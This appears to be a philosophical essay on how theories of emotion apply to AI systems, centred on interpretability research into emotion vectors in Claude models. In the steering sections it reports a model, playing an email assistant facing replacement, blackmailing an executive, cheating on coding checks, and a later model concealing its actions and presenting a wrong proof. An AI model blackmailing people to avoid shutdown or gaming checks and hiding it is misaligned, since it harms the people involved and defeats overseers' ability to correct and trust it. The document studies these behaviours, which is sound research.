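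But the agreement Scherer finds is mostly about emotional episodes. He writes that arguably all major theorists assume that emotions "consist of" a process involving all these components, though Reisenzein does not. Reisenzein can agree that Mary goes through the whole process on election night and still hold that her happiness is only the feeling.

Scherer also praises Moors's 2017 article as a "valiant effort" to show that two theories can be integrated. The article suggests that theorists can combine their explanations. But the combined theory rejects emotion as a scientific category, so it gives little reason to expect them to agree on a definition.

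Perhaps the most important disagreements are about the arrows in Scherer's diagram, which show what affects what. Scherer expects theorists to keep debating which way the arrows should point. He also reports Russell's view that no mechanism is needed to explain how the components come together in an episode. Two theorists could agree on every box in the diagram and still explain very differently why the cyclist swerved.

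### Is the dispute about words or causes?

If we knew every cause and effect in the cyclist's brain and body during those two seconds, we would know whether her urge to swerve came directly from her appraisal of danger or from comparing swerving with braking. We would also know whether her feeling came from her pounding heart or arose in the brain without it. Theorists who disagree about these questions disagree about facts, so at least one of them is wrong.

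Even this complete record couldn't settle whether her fear *was* the urge, the feeling or the whole episode. Frijda and Reisenzein could still argue about which use of the word is closer to everyday speech or more helpful to researchers.

Moors finds that theories differ most sharply about causes, and she classifies them mainly by the mechanisms they propose. She notes that some differences over components disappear once theorists talk about episodes instead of emotions. This fits her view that researchers can make progress without settling what "emotion" refers to.

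Evidence could help settle whether the category is fruitful, though. Suppose researchers found that fear, anger, sadness and joy all affected memory in the same way, but that equally intense states that nobody calls emotions, such as extreme thirst or total absorption in writing a book, didn't affect it that way. Knowing that a state was an emotion would then help us predict something we couldn't predict from its intensity alone, and Moors would have a reason to bring the category back. If memory depended only on how much was at stake, that would support her view that the category adds nothing.

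## What does each answer say about an AI system with only some of the components?

Suppose a program manages deliveries for a florist. An hour before a wedding, the florist's only van breaks down. The program rates this as urgent, bad for an important goal and possibly fixable. It stops working on invoices and makes finding another van its top priority. It has no body, and there is no particular reason to think it feels anything.

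This program is a partial system, meaning it has some of the five components of emotion, or working equivalents, but lacks others. Programs much like it exist. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one called EMA, which keeps checking its progress, outside threats and unmet expectations, and uses the results to decide whether to keep, change or abandon a goal.

### Verdicts on the delivery program

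If we define the components strictly by bodily form, the program has none of them, because it has no brain to do the appraising. A less strict theorist could credit it with two components by counting its rating as an appraisal and its new priorities as an action tendency, while still requiring organs for the somatic component and muscles for the motor one.

It may have more if we define all five by function. It sends an order to a hire company, which is an action. It pauses background jobs to free computing power for the search, which supports the action, as the cyclist's faster heartbeat supported hers. We could also add a part that keeps track of all these changes, since Moors gives feeling the function of monitoring. The verdicts are then as follows:

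| What an emotion is | Program with two components | All five components defined by function |
|---|---|---|
| A feeling | Only if the program is conscious | Only if it is conscious, unless monitoring counts as feeling |
| A judgment of value | Yes, if its rating is a judgment | The same |
| Readiness to act | Yes, if its new priorities are a readiness | The same |
| All five components | No | Yes, if monitoring counts as feeling |
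| Any two components | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinated change in all or most components | No, because two out of five isn't most | Yes, if the changes are coordinated closely enough |

Theorists who identify emotion with feeling can disagree about such a program. James would say that even a conscious program couldn't be afraid, since it has no bodily changes to feel. Reisenzein's theory doesn't require a body, and the program compares events with its goals much as he thinks the mind compares beliefs with desires. But the signals he calls emotions are usually felt, and the program may never feel its own signals.

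Frijda's theory fits the program better, because finding a van took priority over its other work. A critic could reply that the wedding matters to the florist, not to the program. The strength of that reply depends on what makes a goal one's own, which none of the definitions in the table specify.

The any-two rule looks much too broad if we define components by function. A thermostat evaluates the temperature by comparing it with a setting and acts by switching on the heating, so the rule would imply that it has emotions.

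The verdict on coordination also depends on how we score absent components. Suppose every pair of components the program has correlates at 0.9:

| Components the program has | Pairs | Mean if we leave out absent components | Mean if their pairs count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and priorities | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Those two, plus support and action | 6 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| All five, including monitoring | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

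With a cut-off of 0.5, the two-component program passes easily or fails badly depending on a scoring rule that is unrelated to how the program works.

A programmer could also produce these high correlations with a line of code that ties each task's priority to the rating. In the film studies, people's feelings and bodily responses were only loosely related, so if high correlations were enough for an emotion, this simple program would be more emotional than a person watching a sad film.

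### Substitutes for a body and a feeling

Some robots have a plausible substitute for the somatic component. Li and colleagues mention iCub robots that can sense how much power they have left. As the battery runs down, the robots move less often and more cautiously, although nobody gave them the label "anxiety" for this behaviour.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, requires that some internal variable matter to the system's continued operation, and that the system monitor it and change its behaviour accordingly. Zare explains that a robot's battery might meet this requirement when a description of one could not, because a program can ignore the sentence "the battery is low", or contradict it a moment later, but a robot can't carry on with a flat battery. Damaged sensors or overloaded processors could also meet the requirement, and so could a variable expressed in text,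 if the system couldn't disregard it.

The delivery program might qualify, because it can't search for a van without computing power. But if another computer takes over whenever the program runs short, the shortage has no real consequences for it.

Finding a substitute for feeling is harder. A car monitors its own condition, but nobody thinks it feels hot when the temperature light comes on. A theorist can define feeling as whatever does the monitoring, but this definition doesn't capture feeling in the sense of conscious experience. Monitoring could substitute for that only if the right kind of monitoring produced consciousness, and we don't know whether it does.

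### Scherer's two kinds of machine

Scherer (2010), in *Theoretical approaches to the study of emotion in humans and machines*, distinguished two aims engineers might have. Most were working on what he called service robots, which recognise a user's emotion and respond with a suitable expression, such as regret at having to refuse a request. These robots need no emotions, because they choose an expression for its social appropriateness and no internal emotional process produces it.

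An eighteenth-century automaton described in the introduction to the same volume is an early example of expression on its own. A Swiss family of watchmakers built a mechanical woman that played the harmonium while its head, eyes and lips moved and its chest rose and fell in keeping with the music. These movements were well coordinated, but the machine did not appraise anything.

The more ambitious aim was to build agents that actually have emotions, "albeit only virtual or artificial ones". For these agents, Scherer recommended appraisal theories like his own as the best blueprint, because they cover all the components and how they change over time.

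He also saw an advantage in building synchronization into an agent, because it should make the agent more stable. But if engineers make an agent's components change together to match a theory of emotion, that synchronization can't confirm that the agent has emotions.

### Looking for emotions inside Claude

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a large language model, a program that learned to predict text by training on a vast amount of human writing. Its maker, Anthropic, then trained it to play the part of a helpful assistant. It often writes as if it were pleased or worried, which could make it a service robot in Scherer's sense. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for the source of these expressions and reported their findings in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

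A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers in a series of steps called layers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that corresponded to particular emotions:

1. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "calm".
2. They had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every word, or 205,200 stories in all. Each story had to convey the emotion without naming it.
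3. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its internal activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This left a list of numbers, or vector, for what was distinctive about that emotion.
5. They removed patterns that were also prominent when the model read unemotional conversations.

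The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its wording. The researchers gave the model several versions of a message from a user who had taken a painkiller for back pain, varying only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active. This resembles the start of an appraisal, though the danger was to the user rather than to Claude.

### Steering towards desperation

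To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activity or subtracted them while it worked. This is called steering. In one test, Claude played Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The researchers steered at a strength of 0.05, or 5 per cent of the usual size of the model's activity, and counted how often it blackmailed Kyle:

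| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |

The 22 per cent rate is for this one scenario, although Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives it as the rate across a set of scenarios. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognises the scenario as a test so readily that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

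These large changes show that the vectors can affect what the model does, but they don't show that desperation is the usual reason it blackmails people. Sofroniew and colleagues say many other internal patterns are presumably involved too. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect isn't simply that unpleasant emotions produce bad behaviour.

Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail at lower strengths but reduced it at higher ones. At high strength, the model was so furious in its writing that it told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with. This fits P. T. Young's view that strong emotion disorganizes behaviour.

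In another test, the model was given a coding task that it couldn't honestly complete in a way that passed all the checks. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate", and about 70 per cent when they steered it strongly towards "desperate". Yet in one example that they examined closely, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. When they steered it away from "calm" instead, it cheated with outbursts in capital letters. The model's tendency to cheat and its emotional expression therefore don't always match, just as people's faces often don't match their feelings.

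### Whose desperation is it?

The same vectors become active for the emotions of Claude, users and characters in stories. In the blackmail test, activation of the "desperate" vector rose sharply when the model read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. The vector was active again when the model, as Alex, considered what to do. The first rise looks like understanding someone else's desperation. A person can understand desperation without being desperate, so an active vector can't be enough for an emotion.

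Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is most relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, rather than one lasting mood. If Claude writes a story in the middle of a conversation, the vectors temporarily track the character's emotions.

They looked for a more persistent state by training a classifier on conversations in which a character had an emotion but often hid it or talked about something else. The classifier chose among 15 emotions and was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of conversation, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training conversations.

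The model might still track an emotion in a form the classifier missed. The researchers suggest that it may retrieve the emotion from earlier in the conversation when needed. Claude could then seem steadily concerned for an hour because it worked out again at each token that concern was appropriate.

### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as having functional emotions. They mean that Claude's representations of emotion concepts help produce patterns of expression and behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion. They aren't claiming that Claude feels anything, or that its states do everything that emotions do for people.

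In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust uses memory to explain the distinction between functional and felt states. Remembering is an experience for us, but a laptop has a memory in the sense that it stores and retrieves information. Rust concludes that something like an emotion can exist without feelings, because there is no evidence that Claude has any. But the study didn't investigate whether Claude has feelings, so it can't provide an example of emotion without them.

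This is how the study bears on each component:

| Component | Evidence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation, but not only in relation to Claude's own goals |
| Motivational | Steering changes which tasks the model prefers and how often it blackmails or cheats |
| Somatic | It has no body, and the researchers didn't look for a substitute |
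| Motor | It writes and acts through text, and steering affects both |
| Feeling | The researchers didn't study it |

If emotion is readiness to act, or if two components are enough, there is a reasonable case that Claude has emotions. The case is weaker if emotion is judgment, because representing a situation as desperate doesn't always mean judging that one is in it. If emotion requires all five components, Claude doesn't qualify unless we accept substitutes for the body and for feeling. If emotion is coordination among components, the answer depends on whether Claude's evaluations, priorities and expressions affect one another, and steering with a single vector doesn't settle that.

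Asking the model whether it feels anything can't settle the question either. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examines a study by Ren and colleagues, who showed language models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the models had taken part, and asked which conversation had made them happier. They also asked for happiness ratings from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures correlated at 0.47 on average. But a model could answer both questions by working out what an assistant would be expected to enjoy. Williams argues that experiments so far don't adequately distinguish states that work like pleasure and displeasure from preferences, value judgments and role-play.

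### Goldenberg and Gross's objection

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think the Anthropic study doesn't establish even functional emotions. They don't think an emotion needs a face, a heartbeat or conscious feelings, so they don't base their objection on Claude lacking these. They point out that a group can have a collective fear that isn't in any single body. The group's attention narrows to the threat, it decides faster, and these changes last for the whole episode.

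They would accept similar changes in a language model. They require the model to interpret situations flexibly and its emotions to reorganize several kinds of processing for more than a moment. This is close to the version of the coordination answer that defines components by function. They also regard narrowed attention and faster decisions as parts of fear, not consequences of it.

They find that Claude only partly meets the requirement of flexible interpretation. In people, the same emotion goes with different brain activity on different occasions, so they think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of what fear is. This argument is weak because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average can exist even if the individual cases vary a great deal.

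Their more important objection is that the vectors don't reorganize anything. They write that Claude's attention doesn't narrow, its processing doesn't speed up and its motivation doesn't shift. In their view, the "desperate" vector affects what the model writes only in the way any other feature of the text does.

The claim about motivation is hard to reconcile with the results. They themselves say that an action tendency changes how likely a person is to act in a certain way, and steering raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent. They attribute this rise to increasing "desperate" while suppressing "calm", but the researchers tested the two changes separately. They could reply that the researchers imposed the change from outside, and that a real shift in motivation would have to arise and last on its own.

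### Does Claude's attention change?

Goldenberg and Gross base their claim about attention on the fixed structure of each forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Language models like Claude are transformers. While a transformer answers a question, the amount of attention it gives each word changes, although its learned settings stay the same.

At each position in the text, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*. It also computes a list called a key, *k*, for that position and each earlier one. The more closely the query matches the key at position *j*, the more attention that position gets:

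weight on *j* = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. If the scores for the words "fire", "curtain" and "Tuesday", after dividing by √*d*, are 2, 1 and 0, the words get 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the attention. If the score for "fire" rises to 3, they get 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

The model computes its queries and keys from the same internal activity that contains the emotion vectors. An active "afraid" vector could therefore raise the attention score for "fire" and narrow the model's attention without changing its learned weights, just as a person can notice a threat without their brain being rewired.

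This shows only that narrowing is possible. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports how a language model distributed its attention while writing 200 replies to emotional messages. Emotional words got 1.89 times as much attention as the other words in a message. However, the whole message got only 5.8 per cent of the model's attention, and most of the rest went to formatting and to the marker at the start of the text. The result also shows only which words attract attention, whereas Goldenberg and Gross want evidence that an emotional state changes how attention works. Researchers could test this by steering a model towards "afraid" and measuring whether it attends more to threats in the same text.

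A standard transformer uses the same layers for every token, so fear can't speed up its processing by making it skip some of them. But it can write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before it acts, and the length of that chain is a reasonable measure of how quickly it decides.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses some evidence about this from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that steering the model towards negative emotions made it stop and think more and take fewer destructive actions, while steering it towards positive emotions increased such actions. This counts against the claim that emotion vectors don't affect decision speed. But steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait, also made the model more careful, so the effect isn't specific to emotions.

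### Carrying a state from one step to the next

Goldenberg and Gross also require the changes to last, and a single forward pass is too short for that. But a model runs a forward pass for every token it writes. Each pass can draw on keys and other results stored from earlier positions, and the model also reads back its own words. In the Anthropic study, the emotion vectors just before Claude's reply predicted those in the next 20 tokens (a correlation of 0.87) better than the vectors at the end of the user's message did (0.59). So the model seems to prepare an emotional tone and carry it into what it writes.

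Twenty tokens is only a sentence or so, and the tone may fade after that. *From Encoding to Generation* reports that the model's replies matched the emotion of the user's message less closely as they went on, especially when the user was furious. A good reply to a furious person may become calmer, so this isn't necessarily a failure to sustain an emotion.

Agents that work on long tasks can also keep notes, plans and records of earlier conversations. After the van breaks down, the delivery program could write "urgent: no van" in a file and reread it at every step, so its priorities would stay changed for the rest of the morning. Zare doubts that such a file is enough for a continuing emotional life, and asks whether a past event has changed how the agent evaluates things or has merely given it more text to read.

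In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) stored a small language model's emotional activity, as well as text, while it read about an experience. Glover later put part of that activity back when the model met a similar situation. The model's threat ratings then rose more steeply as a situation became more similar to the remembered one (a slope of 0.80, compared with 0.56 without any memory). This shows one way a past state can affect a later evaluation, but Glover had to add the mechanism, so it doesn't show that ordinary language models do this on their own.

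Goldenberg and Gross are right that nobody has shown sustained reorganization across several systems in Claude, but they go too far when they infer from the fixed structure of a forward pass that no such reorganization occurs. Some of the AI systems that Li and colleagues review already use emotion-like states to direct attention, reorder tasks or change a robot's speed. A single state that did all three throughout an episode would come close to meeting Goldenberg and Gross's standard, and an engineer could probably build it.

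### Zare on partial integration

Zare takes a middle position and applies to emotions the standards that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2025 for deciding whether a language model has beliefs. The strongest evidence is for the standard of use, because steering the vectors changes behaviour. But Zare calls this a weak form of use, since amplifying any concept might change behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that the vectors jointly affect appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act, as an emotion would.

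The other standards fit emotions less well. The model represents similar emotions in similar ways, which is some evidence of coherence, but researchers haven't systematically tested whether its representations stay the same when they reword a text. Emotions can't be accurate in the way beliefs can, only appropriate, and we need a further theory to say when they are appropriate.

Zare concludes that current language models have a limited but genuine emotional organization, while Goldenberg and Gross conclude that Claude falls short of functional emotion. They agree that steering affects behaviour, and neither finds evidence of broad integration. They differ mostly about how much integration a system needs to be called "emotional".

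Zare also accepts that a model could learn how emotions are related just from human text. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) supports this. Hollowell repeated part of the Anthropic study on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had never been trained as an assistant. The main dimension of its emotion vectors matched human ratings of pleasantness almost as well as Claude's did (a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.81). Even the fixed vectors that represent individual tokens before Gemma processes any context gave a correlation of 0.48. A human-like arrangement of emotion vectors is therefore poor evidence that a model has emotions. Hollowell didn't test steering, so the evidence about behaviour still comes from Claude.

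### Emotions or situations?

Peiris suggests that the vectors may not represent emotions. People use emotional language to describe certain situations, such as running out of options. A "desperate" vector might therefore represent the situation rather than the emotion, and the situation might drive the behaviour.

The results for Mythos Preview give this some support. The "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck on a problem and fell when it found a way forward, even by cheating. When the model tried to prove something unprovable, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks this is odd if the vectors are emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But appraisal theorists would expect satisfaction to depend on what someone believes, and people are also pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

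Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating in Sonnet 4.5, the model should have sounded desperate. That doesn't follow either, since people's feelings often don't show on their faces.

An appraisal theorist may see little conflict between the situational explanation and an emotional one. Peiris suggests that the model might represent, for example, how constrained it is, how many actions are open to it and whether the consequences are reversible. Scherer's appraisal checks assess similar features, such as urgency, control and power. If the model represents these features in relation to its own goals, and they change its priorities, then the situational explanation describes two components of an emotion. The two explanations compete only if the model represents the situation without evaluating it.

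Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic reported activity related to concealment in these episodes but didn't report the emotion vectors. If the vectors were flat while the model was hiding something, they would not capture whatever drove that behaviour.

Another result for Mythos Preview suggests that findings about one model may not carry over to the next. In Sonnet 4.5, the "blissful" vector correlated at 0.71 with how much the model preferred an activity. In later tests of several models, preferences correlated with the intensity of the active emotions (0.35 to 0.43), but their correlation with the emotions' pleasantness ranged from −0.14 to 0.22.

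### Coordination or a shared response to the text?

When a language model reads that it has seven minutes left, it may rate the situation as urgent, change its priorities and start writing in capitals. These changes may influence one another, or the model may have learned three separate responses to the same words. Steering the model with a "desperate" vector doesn't show which is true, because the vector could affect each response separately.

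Researchers need to change one component while keeping the text the same. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) shows a simple version of this in a simulated crowd, where each person is a language model with a stored emotional state. The researchers first kept that state neutral and changed the scene to see how the scene affected the emotion. Then they kept the scene harmless and set the state to panicked, elated, calm or angry to see how the state affected expression. This separates the two effects, but it doesn't test whether expression or priorities affect the state in turn.

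A fuller experiment could use the delivery program, if a language model ran it. Researchers would give the model the same report of the broken-down van each time, and briefly change only its internal estimate of how controllable the problem was. They would then stop steering and measure its priorities and attention a few sentences later. In other runs, they would change its priorities and measure its estimate of control. The possible explanations predict different results:

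| Explanation | If researchers change the appraisal | If researchers change the priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Separate responses to the same text | Priorities stay the same | Appraisal stays the same |
| Appraisal drives priorities | Priorities change | Appraisal stays the same |
| Each influences the other | Priorities change | Appraisal changes |

If steering makes the model write "this is hopeless", its later responses may only be responses to that sentence. To rule this out, researchers should run one version of the experiment with every word fixed in advance, including the words the model would normally write. Any remaining effect of the steering must have passed through the model's internal activity.

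Researchers should then repeat the experiment and let the model write freely. In a standard transformer, later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones except through the words the model writes and reads again. If the model appraises events in earlier layers and sets priorities in later ones, its priorities can affect its appraisals only through what it writes. Researchers shouldn't ignore this influence, since people also work themselves up by what they say, but they should report it separately.

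They would also need comparisons. Adding a random vector of the same size would show whether any disturbance has these effects, and adding a vector for "perfectionist" would show whether the effects are specific to emotion. The researchers should also give the model a demanding task with little at stake, such as a long multiplication. If its components influenced one another just as strongly during that task, the researchers would have found a kind of coordination that can occur without emotion, as it does in a sprinter.
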